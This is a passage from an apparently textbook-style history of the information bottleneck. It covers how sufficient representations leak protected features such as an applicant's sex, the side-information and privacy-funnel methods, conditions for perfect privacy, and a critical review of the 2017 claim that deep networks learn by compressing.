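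### A sufficient representation must leak

The theorem doesn't apply to the applicant's sex, which predicts repayment, and here sufficiency has the opposite effect. Suppose S adds nothing about Y for someone who has all of X. This is always so when S is part of X. Then every sufficient T satisfies

I(T;S) ≥ I(S;Y)

The proof starts from the sufficiency of T, which means that X adds no information about Y once T is known. S also adds none once X is known, so I(S;Y|T) = 0 and S → T → Y is a Markov chain. By the data processing inequality, S can't carry more information about Y than it carries about T, which proves the claim. Informally, if T predicts repayment as well as the full application does, it must already contain whatever made sex useful for predicting repayment.

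A sufficient representation therefore can't be invariant to any feature that predicts the target. This holds for any encoder, regardless of how much data it learned from.

The lower bound is exact in the noiseless case. Zhao and colleagues proved that when X determines both Y and S, the smallest leakage among sufficient representations is I(S;Y), which T = Y achieves.

With noisy labels, the leakage can be much higher. A sum S + V of 0 or 2 determines the applicant's sex, while a sum of 1 leaves both sexes equally likely, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. Every sufficient representation determines S + V, so it must leak at least this much. Compressing T = X to T = S + V cuts the leakage from 1 bit to 0.5 bits without losing any information about Y. Further compression would lose information about Y, and 0.5 bits is still more than four times the lower bound.

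The gap has a simple form. For a sufficient T, the chain S → T → Y gives

I(T;S) = I(S;Y) + I(T;S|Y)

The first part is the information the label gives about S. The second is the information T gives about S to someone who already knows the label, which is 0.381 bits in the example. This second part is zero exactly when separation holds. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) uses the same split for networks trained on graphs, where the protected information is which nodes are linked. It calls the first part irreducible and treats the second as excess leakage.

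Whether a better encoder can eliminate the excess depends on how X and Y are related. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied the case where users send a service a representation of their data instead of the data itself. They required T to reveal no more about any attribute than the label does. Such a T exists if Y is a function of X. If every label is possible for every input, as in the running example, only a T independent of X qualifies, and it is useless for predicting Y.

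They also give a quantitative version. If T carries more than γ bits about Y, then there is some attribute for which knowing T in addition to Y multiplies the chance of a correct guess by more than 2^γ. For S + V, one such attribute is whether the two bits agree. The label doesn't help in guessing this, but S + V reveals it, so the chance of a correct guess doubles. The attribute need not be the protected one. For example, T = V also leaks something beyond the label, but it leaks the applicant's savings. Stadler and colleagues therefore rule out hiding everything except the label, but leave open the possibility of hiding one named feature.

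### Compressing harder

Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, write that the bottleneck objective "cannot remove" features correlated with Y. This is true when T is sufficient for Y, but the objective also allows representations that lose some information about Y. At β = 0, a constant encoder is optimal, and its output contains no information about S. So a low enough β might remove S and still leave a useful T.

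Lowering I(X;T) limits the leakage, since T can't carry more information about S than about X. But the same cap also limits the information the designer wants to keep. In the running example, an encoder carries at most 0.32 bits about Y for each bit it keeps about X. Using the cap alone to guarantee leakage below 0.1 bits would therefore leave at most 0.032 bits about repayment, out of a possible 0.266.

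The lower bound also weakens when T is not sufficient, becoming I(S;Y) − I(S;Y|T), as *Beyond Homophily* also notes for graphs. The subtracted term is at most the information about Y that T has lost, so lowering the bound by a tenth of a bit means losing at least a tenth of a bit of information about Y. Once the bound reaches zero, nothing in the objective drives the actual leakage to zero.

The table compares five encoders. The fourth row is the three-codeword encoder at β = 5 from the discussion of the iterative algorithm.

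| Encoder | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Leakage about ink | Leakage about sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = X | 3 | 0.266 | 1 | 1 |
| T = (S, V) | 2 | 0.266 | 0 | 1 |
| T = S + V | 1.5 | 0.266 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three codewords, β = 5 | 0.54 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.23 |
| T = V | 1 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |

The encoder at β = 5 carries roughly half as much information about repayment as S + V does, and roughly half as much about sex. It carries only slightly more information about repayment than V does, but it leaks 0.23 bits about sex, while V leaks none.

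At every β, the optimal encoder in this example either leaks information about sex or predicts nothing about repayment. The encoder amounts to a compressor acting on S + V, and β controls only that compressor, as *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) also proves. The compressor receives only the sum, so its output can't depend on which bit contributed a 1. For T to be independent of sex, the compressor would have to send sums of 0 and 2 to each codeword with the same probabilities. But then the probability of repayment is 0.5 given any codeword, so T doesn't help predict it.

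For other distributions, compression can remove the protected feature and still keep information that predicts Y. In the earlier Gaussian example with four directions, the one most weakly tied to Y enters T only when β exceeds 10. If that direction is the protected feature, a β of 9 gives a T that uses the other three and is exactly invariant to S, even though S predicts Y. If the protected feature is the direction most closely tied to Y, T contains information about it at every β that allows any prediction. Stronger compression removes the weakest predictors first, so it works only when the protected feature is a weak predictor, whereas people usually worry about protected features that are strong predictors.

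Dropping a column of the data does not necessarily remove the information in it. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) distinguishes two effects of the bottleneck: it makes T less informative about nuisances, and it drops factors that are redundant given others. A protected feature can be redundant in this sense. Suppose repayment depends only on a binary postcode, which matches S for 90% of applicants. The minimal sufficient representation is then the postcode, and the encoder ignores the column for S. The leakage is still 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, because the postcode predicts S.

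### Choosing a cleaner target

The other reply is to change Y. In Tishby and colleagues' method, the user specifies what matters by choosing the target, so choosing one unrelated to S might make S a nuisance. In speech recognition, where S is the speaker, the target may already be almost independent of S. If speakers read sentences assigned to them at random, the words are independent of who is speaking, and a representation can predict the transcript without identifying the speaker.

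For loans, whether a different target would help depends on why sex predicts the label. If the label records the opinions of biased loan officers, actual repayment might be a cleaner target. But if sex also predicts repayment, for whatever historical reason, accurate repayment records will reflect that. A target independent of sex would then have to measure something other than repayment, which the lender may not want to predict.

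Even a target that is independent of S may not be clean enough. Suppose savings predict repayment well for one sex and poorly for the other:

| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| S = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The entries are the chance of repayment. Both sexes repay half the time, so S is independent of Y and counts as a nuisance, and the lower bound on leakage is zero. But the four kinds of applicant each have a different chance of repaying, so any sufficient representation distinguishes all of them and reveals S completely. As with noisy labels, a sufficient representation can hide S only if S is independent of the predicted probability p(y|x), not just of the label. A lender who checked only that repayment rates were equal would miss this leakage.

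The lender can also replace the repayment label with an artificial target that depends only on savings. In the original example, averaging the chance of repayment over the two sexes gives 0.3 for applicants without savings and 0.7 for those with them. If the lender draws an artificial label from these probabilities and runs the bottleneck on it, the minimal sufficient representation is T = V, which leaks nothing about S and still carries 0.119 bits about actual repayment. This works partly because V is independent of S here; if savings were correlated with sex, V would leak too. The lender also has to specify which column is S before doing the averaging.

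## First repairs: side information in 2002 and the privacy funnel in 2014

Chechik and Tishby worked on this gap in their 2002 paper, *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*. They observed that a target containing only what the user cares about is often unavailable. For example, a biologist looking for genes involved in a disease can use gene activity in diseased tissue as the target, but much of that activity also occurs in healthy tissue. It may be easier to specify what is irrelevant. The biologist can supply measurements from healthy tissue as a second data set and ask for a representation that is informative about the diseased tissue data and uninformative about the healthy tissue data.

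If S stands for the irrelevant variable, their method minimises

L = I(X;T) − β [I(T;Y) − γ I(T;S)]

The number γ (gamma) sets how strongly the objective penalises information about S. At γ = 0.5, keeping one bit about S is penalised as much as losing half a bit about Y, and at γ = 0 the objective is the original bottleneck. A year earlier, Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, in *Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, had penalised the information that two learned representations share, so that each would capture a different aspect of the data. The 2002 penalty instead applies to information about a variable that the user specifies.

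### The new encoder equation

The derivation follows the one from 1999, where the information lost about Y became an average divergence. T depends on S only through X, so the information lost about S is likewise the average of D(p(s|x)‖p(s|t)). Substituting both into the objective gives

L = I(X;T) + β × average of [D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) − γ D(p(s|x)‖p(s|t))] + a constant

Solving for p(t|x) as before gives

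p(t|x) = [p(t)/Z(x)] × 2^(−β [D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) − γ D(p(s|x)‖p(s|t))])

The equations for p(t) and p(y|t) stay the same, and the equation for p(s|t) has the same form as the one for p(y|t). An input still tends to go to codewords whose distribution of Y is close to its own, but now also to codewords whose distribution of S is far from its own. In the running example S is part of X, so the second divergence is −log₂ of the share of applicants in codeword t who have the same sex as applicant x. Each applicant therefore tends to go to codewords in which their own sex is rare, which mixes the sexes.

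The equations use only the tables p(x,y) and p(x,s), so Y and S can come from separate data sets that have X in common.

### Why the algorithm may not converge

Tishby and colleagues prove convergence using a quantity that has a lower bound and that no update raises. The minus sign on the divergence for S breaks both conditions. Setting p(s|t) to its correct value minimizes the average divergence for S, and because this divergence is subtracted, the update raises the quantity. The quantity also has no lower bound, since the divergence is infinite if p(s|t) gives zero probability to a value of S that occurs.

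The effect appears in a simple case where X is just the fair bit S and Y is unrelated to it, so the best encoder is a constant. Suppose the updates start from two equally common codewords, with S = 1 for 60% of the inputs in one and 40% of those in the other. Each update multiplies the log-odds of S within a codeword by −βγ. If βγ = 2, the share of inputs with S = 1 in the first codeword goes from 60% to 31%, then 84%, then 4%. The swings grow until T reveals S almost completely, which is the worst possible outcome. If βγ is below 1, the swings die out and the algorithm finds the constant encoder.

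For any fixed number of codewords, the objective has a minimum, because it is continuous and never falls below −β I(X;Y), but the updates may not find it. Chechik and Tishby instead explain the problem by writing that there may be no feasible solution at some settings of the weights, though they say convergence is guaranteed for some range of settings. For their experiments, they used a sequential procedure, similar to the standard clustering algorithm k-means, that scores hard clusterings directly.

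### How much a penalty removes

When β is very large, only I(T;Y) − γ I(T;S) matters. In the running example, T = V scores 0.119 at every γ, because it leaks nothing about S, while T = S + V scores 0.266 − 0.5γ. V scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.29. At a finite β the threshold is lower by 1/β, because V is also shorter. So a designer who names S and sets γ high enough can make V score higher than S + V, which never happens with the original bottleneck at large β.

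V is still not the best encoder. We can start with T = V and, for applicants with S + V = 1, replace the codeword with a third one, "unclear", with probability m. This gives V when m = 0 and S + V when m = 1.

| Encoder | I(T;Y) | I(T;S) | Score at γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = S + V (m = 1) | 0.266 | 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.116 | −0.234 |
| m = 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.061 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.101 |
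| m = 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.008 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| T = V (m = 0) | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

For small m, the gain in information about repayment is about 0.063m bits and the leakage is about 0.18m² bits, so however large γ is, a small enough m gives a net improvement on V. A weighted penalty can therefore make the leakage as small as the designer likes, but in this example never exactly zero.

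The penalty also changes the effect of a large β. Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, note that for hard clusterings, T = X satisfies the original objective at very large β, even though it compresses nothing. With a penalty on irrelevant information, they write, compression "emerges naturally" even in this limit. This is true of their penalty, which covers everything in X that isn't about Y. A penalty on the applicant's sex alone doesn't have this effect, because T = V and T = (V, N) get the same score at very large β, and only the I(X;T) term removes the ink colour.

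*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) mentions an improved formulation, the conditional information bottleneck, which rewards I(T;Y|S), the information T adds about Y for someone who already knows S. Repeating S therefore does not raise the score. In the running example, V scores 0.147 bits. A T that records only whether S and V agree gets the same score, because anyone who knows S can then work out V, but agreement on its own carries no information about repayment. The conditional version therefore suits a user who will have S when making predictions, while a lender who must predict without S could end up with a useless T.

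### Experiments with side information

Chechik and Tishby first built a synthetic table of co-occurrences between X and Y with two conflicting patterns, one strong and one weak. The original bottleneck, asked for two clusters, split X according to the strong pattern. They then made a table for S that contained only a pattern similar to the strong one. With this table as side information, the method split X according to the weak pattern instead, although they had not specified which part of the first table to disregard.

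For a harder test, they tried to separate posts about IBM PC hardware from posts about Mac hardware, which use very similar words. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussions. X is a word, Y is the hardware post it appears in, and S is the post it appears in from one of four science groups (cryptography, electronics, medicine and space). They clustered the 2,000 most frequent words and scored each cluster by its relevance to the hardware posts minus its relevance to the science posts. They then used the highest-scoring clusters to sort the hardware posts into two groups, and used the true labels only to check the result. Side information raised mean accuracy from about 55% to about 63%.

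With two groups of equal size, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the original method was barely better than chance, and the new one was still wrong more than a third of the time. The experiment measured only accuracy, not how much T revealed about S. It showed that specifying something irrelevant can help T find the relevant part of the data, which was the purpose in 2002. Chechik and Tishby also warn that using different side data amounts to "asking different questions" about the same data.

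### Continuous features

Clusters are a crude representation of something like a face. In 2003, *Sufficient Dimensionality Reduction with Irrelevance Statistics*, by Globerson, Chechik and Tishby, extended the idea to continuous features. The method looks for a function φ(x), a short list of numbers for each x, that is as close as possible to sufficient for Y and ancillary for S. An ancillary statistic, another idea of Fisher's, carries no information about a parameter.

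Ordinary mutual information doesn't work as a score here, because any φ that gives every x a different number keeps all the information in X, however badly the numbers are chosen. Globerson and colleagues therefore use only the averages of φ. They take all joint distributions of X and Y that have the right overall frequencies and the right average of φ for each y, and find the one with the least mutual information. That minimum, I_M, is the amount of dependence between X and Y that can be inferred from the averages alone. The method maximises I_M for Y minus λ times I_M for S, where λ plays the role of γ.

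Alternating updates can fail for the same reason as in the 2002 method, so Globerson and colleagues used gradient ascent instead, which requires solving an inner optimisation problem at every step.

As λ grows, the solution can change abruptly. In one test, Y indexed 100 photographs of men lit from the left or the right, and S indexed 100 similar photographs of women. At low λ, the single best feature was the direction of the light. At about λ = 1.45, it switched to a pattern that distinguished between men but not between women. At much higher values it became noise, because only the penalty for information about S then mattered. The researchers suggest using such jumps to find interesting values of λ.

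Globerson and colleagues compared their method with others on 26 photographs each of five men, with varied light and expression. The side information was 26 photographs of a sixth man. His photographs show the same changes of light and expression but only one identity, so they indicate what to ignore without any labels for light or expression. The researchers measured how often a photograph's nearest neighbours in the new representation showed the same man. Their method scored over 30% higher than the next best, a variant of principal component analysis that uses the same side information. They needed identity labels for separate training data to choose λ and the number of features.

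Light and expression are nuisances in this test because every man appears under all the conditions. The test therefore doesn't cover the harder case of a protected feature that helps predict Y.

### The privacy funnel

Privacy researchers arrived at a related problem from the other direction. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014), a user wants to share data X with a company, for instance film ratings in return for recommendations, without revealing a private fact S, such as their politics. The user releases a distorted version T and chooses the encoder that solves

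minimise I(T;S), subject to I(X;T) ≥ R

The company is both the intended recipient and the possible attacker. If it assigns a probability to each value of S, and its loss is the logarithmic loss from the bottleneck, then seeing T reduces its average loss by exactly I(T;S). Makhdoumi and colleagues also show that low leakage protects against attackers with other goals. If the loss from a guess is never more than L, seeing T reduces the attacker's average loss by at most 2√2 × L × √I(T;S), with information measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). This bound can be loose. For the encoder with m = 0.5 above, it limits the increase in the share of correct guesses to 0.58, while the true increase is 0.125.

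They call the funnel "actually the opposite optimization" to the bottleneck:

| | Bottleneck | Privacy funnel |
|---|---|---|
| Second variable | Y, to be predicted | S, to be hidden |
| I(X;T) | as small as possible | at least R |
| Information about the second variable | at least a chosen amount | as small as possible |
| Not in the problem | S | Y |

For a given pair of variables, each encoder can be plotted as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and T's information about the second variable on the vertical axis. *Bottleneck Problems* explains that these points fill a convex region, with the bottleneck curve as its upper edge and the funnel as its lower edge. In the running example, with S as the second variable, the region is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 0). Running the bottleneck with S as its target would trace the upper edge, where T leaks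 as much about S as possible for a given I(X;T). The encoder T = S is at the corner (1, 1) on that edge. The funnel follows the lower edge, where T can keep up to 2 bits of the input without leaking anything about S, and any further information it keeps is about S.

The lower edge has this shape because I(T;S) = I(X;T) − I(X;T|S), and the subtracted term can't exceed H(X|S), the part of the input that S doesn't determine. Leakage is therefore always at least R − H(X|S). *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) proves that this bound is exact when X consists of S and an independent part, as it does here. If X is instead a function of S, every bit released is about S.

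### Why the funnel is hard to solve

The leakage I(T;S) is a convex function of the encoder, which normally makes minimisation easy, but the constraint makes it difficult here. I(X;T) is convex too, so the encoders with I(X;T) below a limit form a convex set, but those above one generally don't. For example, T = V and T = 1 − V each keep one bit of X. The average of their two probability tables sends every input to either codeword with equal probability and keeps nothing, so averaging two allowed encoders can break the constraint. The region of achievable points is still convex, because mixing two encoders there means using one or the other at random and recording which one was used.

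The bottleneck and the funnel also share the expression I(X;T) − β I(T;S), with S as the second variable in both. Minimising it gives the bottleneck, and maximising it gives the funnel. The 1999 updates search for its stationary points, but Makhdoumi and colleagues note that they are not guaranteed to reach a minimum or a maximum. Bruno and Vaccaro proved that the funnel is also NP-hard, even to approximate within an error of order 1/|X|².

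Makhdoumi and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that starts with T = X and repeatedly merges the two codewords whose merger lowers the leakage most, as long as I(X;T) stays at or above R. In the running example with R = 2, it merges each of the four inputs with S = 0 with one of the four with S = 1, and stops with no leakage. There are 24 ways to pair them, and the algorithm's criterion ranks them equally. Only four keep V and its 0.119 bits about repayment, sixteen keep half of that information, and four keep none. The funnel has no term for Y, so it doesn't account for usefulness, just as the bottleneck doesn't account for leakage.

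The privacy funnel paper tested its algorithm on 1994 US census data, with age and income level as S, and age, gender and education as X. A reversed version of the algorithm searched for the most leakage at each level of I(X;T), and the gap between the two curves shows how much more a carelessly chosen encoder could leak about S. Since both algorithms can miss the optimum, the true gap may be wider. Age is part of both X and S, so releasing age accurately could not fully protect S.

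### When perfect privacy is possible

Perfect privacy means that T reveals something about X and nothing about S. Each input x has a list of probabilities p(s|x), one for each value of S. Calmon and colleagues show that, if X and S have finitely many values, perfect privacy is possible exactly when these lists are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, equals zero. This always happens when X has more possible values than S. If X has only two values, it happens only when X is independent of S.

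The proof also shows how to build T. Linear dependence means that some function f(x), not always zero, averages to zero for every value of S. Let T be 1 with probability ½ + ε f(x), with ε small enough to keep this between 0 and 1. This probability averages ½ over the inputs with any given S, so T is independent of S. In the running example, f can be +1 for applicants with savings and −1 for those without, and ε = ½ gives T = V.

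This works even when savings are correlated with sex. Suppose there are equal numbers of each sex, and 40% of applicants with S = 0 have savings, compared with 80% of those with S = 1. V now leaks information about S, but the following encoder doesn't. Each entry is the probability that T = 1.

| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| S = 1 | 0 | 0.625 |

The overall chance of a 1 is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.5 for S = 0 and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for S = 1. T therefore carries no information about sex, yet applicants with savings are still more likely to get a 1. This works only if the encoder reads S and treats applicants with the same savings differently. If a lender deletes the column for sex and keeps only savings, the two remaining inputs have different lists, so perfect privacy becomes impossible.

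For some continuous data, the leakage is zero only when T carries no information about X. *Bottleneck Problems* shows this for the case where X and S are correlated numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution and T is X plus Gaussian noise. Encoding n independent records together, rather than one at a time, gains nothing for the bottleneck. For the funnel, it sometimes lowers the leakage per record, which Calmon and colleagues compare to hiding a needle in a haystack.

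A private T may still be useless for predicting Y. Zhong and colleagues therefore call perfect privacy nontrivial only if T is independent of S and still depends on Y. This requires a set of weights on the values of x for which the weighted sum of the lists p(s|x) is zero but the weighted sum of the lists p(y|x) is not. If sex were the only thing in the application that affected repayment, no such weights would exist, and hiding sex would remove all information about repayment. The same limit appears in later work on erasing a concept from a neural network's representation.

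Their problem combines all three requirements: maximise I(T;Y) subject to I(X;T) ≤ R and I(T;S) = 0. Because the last condition is imposed exactly, there is no need to search for a γ that brings the leakage to zero, and in the running example no such γ exists. If R is large enough that the limit on I(X;T) has no effect, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. For the original loan data, the solution is T = V, so a representation that carries no information about sex can carry at most 0.119 bits about repayment. This solution requires R to be at least 1 bit. When R is half a bit, the best private encoder flips V 11% of the time, and its output carries 0.071 bits about repayment.

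The linear program no longer applies for budgets this tight, so Zhong and colleagues provide an iterative algorithm. They prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to a solution that small changes can't improve to first order, though this may not be the best solution overall. Like the earlier algorithms, it needs complete probability tables. Later neural network methods used estimated penalties instead.

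## The claim that deep networks learn by compressing, 2015 to 2017

By 2015, neural networks were winning competitions in image and speech recognition, but nobody had a satisfactory theory of why. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each a list of numbers with one number per neuron. Each neuron computes its number by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applying a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches the labels. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that the bottleneck, until then a method for computing representations, could also explain what these layers do.

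### Layers as points on a plane

Each layer depends only on the one before it, so the layers extend the Markov chain of the original method:

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ

where Ŷ is the network's prediction. By the data processing inequality, neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can rise from one layer to the next. If a layer loses information about Y, no later layer can recover it.

Tishby and Zaslavsky treat a whole layer as a single variable T and plot it on the information plane, which has the same axes as the bottleneck curve, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. A network's layers form a path from the input, in the upper right, down and left towards the prediction. Because relabelling the values of T leaves mutual information unchanged, a layer's position doesn't depend on what its individual neurons encode, and networks of very different shapes can share a path.

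Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the bottleneck curve as the ideal for every layer. Each layer should keep what predicts Y and as little else as possible, with β falling from layer to layer so that early layers keep more detail than later ones. They also conjectured that the best positions for layers on the curve lie just past the critical values of β, where the optimal representation changes its structure.

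Tishby and Zaslavsky argue that compression helps a network generalize, meaning perform well on cases outside its training data. I(T;Y) measured on a training sample of n cases may be higher than its true value. A 2010 theorem by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby bounds this error by an amount proportional to K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of values T can take and |Y| is the number of labels. Tishby and Zaslavsky replace K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of codewords. Reducing I(X;T) by one bit then halves the bound, as would using four times as much data. "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", they write, but this doesn't follow, because the theorem bounds the worst case and a network with a loose bound may still generalize well.

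The 2015 paper contains no experiments, and its plot of a typical network's path is hypothetical. It makes no claim about phases of training. Tishby and Zaslavsky wrote that there was "no reason to believe" existing training algorithms would reach the optimal point for a finite sample. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, then reported that ordinary training brings the layers very close to the bottleneck curve.

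### The 2017 experiment

Placing a layer on the plane requires the joint distribution of X and Y, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby built a small artificial problem. The input is 12 bits, each standing for one of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. This gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. A function f(x) measures a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere rotates, and the label is 1 with probability

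p(Y = 1|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(f(x) − θ)))

The threshold θ makes the two labels about equally common. The constant g sets how sharply the probability changes at the threshold. They chose g large enough to make I(X;Y) about 0.99 bits, so the pattern almost determines the label. By their count, the patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another. Identifying the group takes at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits and is enough to predict the label, so at least half of the 12 bits in the input are useless for prediction.

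The standard network had up to seven fully connected hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The neurons used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, except at the output, which used a similar curve from 0 to 1. The caption to the plot of averaged paths gives different layer sizes, 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, including input and output. That network has 282 connections, the number that Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) reported.

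Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent. For each small random batch of training cases, this method calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training data is an epoch. The loss was the logarithmic loss, with no added term to keep the network simple. They trained 50 networks, each with different starting weights and a different random 85% of the patterns, for up to 10,000 epochs. They repeated this with 45% and 5% of the patterns.

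Some later papers misdescribe the data used in the 2017 paper. For example, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, say that its networks learned from the MNIST digits. The 2017 paper used MNIST only to study gradients, and did not place any MNIST network on the information plane. Quanta Magazine reports that Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv saw the same two phases of training in later MNIST runs with much larger networks, but those runs were not part of the paper.

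### How they measured information

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the information in a layer by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replacing each neuron's output with its bin number. T is the list of bin numbers for the layer. Each pattern always produces the same list, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T), which they could compute by running all 4,096 patterns through the network. For I(T;Y) they used the true label probabilities of all the patterns, including those outside the training sample, so this quantity reflects performance on new data.

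Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain that the bins are essential because a tanh network with random starting weights almost certainly gives any two patterns different outputs. Without bins, every layer would hold log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training, and with continuous inputs I(X;T) would be infinite. With 30 bins, each bin is 0.067 wide, so outputs of 0.95 and 0.99 count as equal.

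Compression in this experiment therefore means that the outputs for different patterns fall into the same bins. The network does not round its outputs, so the next layer still receives 0.95 or 0.99. Much of the later dispute is about this difference between the binned and actual outputs.

### Why the labels are noisy

In a section on what they call the "crucial role of noise", Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby explain that mutual information does not depend on what the inputs look like. Suppose one rule labels half the patterns 1 because they share some simple property, and another labels a fixed, randomly chosen half 1. I(X;Y) is 1 bit in both cases and the bottleneck curve is the same, although a network could learn only the first rule from examples.

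They fix this by making the label random, as described above. A pattern near the threshold then has a probability near 0.5, while one far from it has a probability near 0 or 1. The probabilities now carry information about distance from the boundary between the labels, and so about how complicated that boundary is.

This is of limited help. With I(X;Y) at 0.99 bits, nearly all the probabilities must be close to 0 or 1, so they contain little information about distance. Shuffling the patterns along with their probabilities still leaves every information quantity unchanged. Noise in the label doesn't make the layers noisy, so only the bins keep I(X;T) from taking trivial values.

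### Fitting, then compressing

Before training, the later layers hold little information about the label. Over the first few hundred epochs, I(T;Y) rises in the layers. Then I(X;T) falls slowly for thousands of epochs. These stages are now usually called the fitting phase and the compression phase. The 50 networks follow very similar paths, despite their different starting weights and data.

One would expect I(T;Y) to rise, since the loss rewards it. The fall in I(X;T) surprised Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby because no term in the loss rewards it. They saw both phases again with a different network and a rule that lacked the rotational symmetry. A first hidden layer of 12 neurons was an exception. It stayed in the upper right corner and lost no information, although they write that all layers compress eventually.

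### The proposed mechanism

Their explanation is that the randomness of gradient descent causes the compression. The argument has five steps:

1. Early in training, the gradients from different batches mostly agree. Their average is much larger than their spread, so the weights drift in a consistent direction and the error falls quickly.
2. Once the error is small, the average gradient becomes tiny, while the differences between batches remain. In the main experiment this happened after about 350 epochs, around the time the paths turned left.
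3. From then on the weights move almost at random, like a particle diffusing in a liquid, except that the gradient pushes back when a move raises the training error.
4. A diffusing particle spreads out as far as its container allows. Likewise, the weights approach the distribution with the highest entropy among those that keep the training error low.
5. This in turn maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains after seeing the layer. H(X) is fixed, so I(X;T) falls.

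The last step is the weakest because the entropy in step 4 describes a population of possible networks, while I(X;T) describes a single network with definite weights. Random weights also do not necessarily make a layer lose information about its input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that, in the early layers, "even random weights keep most of the mutual information" about X and Y. They say they present a rigorous analysis elsewhere.

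The evidence for the mechanism is mostly about timing. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), includes a revised version of the paper in which he varied the batch size and found that the start of compression and the change in the gradients shifted together. The theory predicts this, but the falling training error might cause both. The 2017 paper also reports that the weights grew significantly during training. Large weights push tanh outputs towards −1 and 1, and so into the outermost bins, which could lower the measured I(X;T) even if randomness played no part. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues later tested this explanation in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019).

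### Does compression explain generalization?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", which means learning chance patterns in the training sample that don't hold for new cases. The thesis says only that they suspect compression helps. It also cites later work with Amichai Painsky, according to which M bits of compression are equivalent to multiplying the number of training examples by 2^M.

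The 2017 results don't support such a simple exchange rate. In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) mostly rose during the compression phase. In those trained on 5%, or about 200 patterns, compression significantly reduced it, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute this overfitting largely to the compression. Only the networks trained on the larger sample learned which differences between patterns mattered. Compression can remove useful as well as useless information, and we can't tell from a fall in I(X;T) alone which was lost.

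### Are the trained layers optimal?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested whether the layers were optimal by putting each trained layer's p(y|t) into the 1999 encoder equation, which gives the optimal encoder for each β. They then chose the β whose encoder had the smallest average divergence from the layer's actual encoder. Five layers were "remarkably close" to the bottleneck curve, the curve's slope at each layer matched 1/β, and β fell with depth, as the 2015 paper had proposed.

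Closeness to the curve is weak evidence on its own, because the curve is flat once I(T;Y) reaches its maximum of 0.99 bits. Even T = X, which compresses nothing, lies on it. Agreement between the encoders is a stricter test, but it can't be exact, because the bins make each layer a hard encoder, whereas the optimal encoder at any finite β is soft. Tishby and Zaslavsky had already noted that getting closer to the optimum requires random layers. The 2017 paper reports agreement only "within our numerical precision".

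### What extra layers are for

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's remaining claim is that hidden layers help mainly by making training faster. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns. The network with one hidden layer still had a low I(T;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while the output of the network with six had all the relevant information within 400 epochs.

They explain this by diffusion. In simple diffusion, entropy grows only with the logarithm of time, so the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. If each layer starts from the compressed output of the one before, it has less left to compress. Suppose compressing by c units takes e^c steps. Compressing by six units at once would then take about 403 steps, but six layers that each compress by one unit would take about 16 in total.

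The timing fits this explanation poorly. In the main experiment, diffusion began only after about 350 epochs. If the same was true here, the six-layer network learned most of what it needed during the fitting phase, which the diffusion argument doesn't cover. In the thesis, using k layers also cut the time to reach 98% accuracy by a factor of roughly k^1.8, so five layers would be about 19 times as fast as one. This speedup follows a power law instead of the exponential expected in the 2017 paper.

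### Why the theory attracted attention

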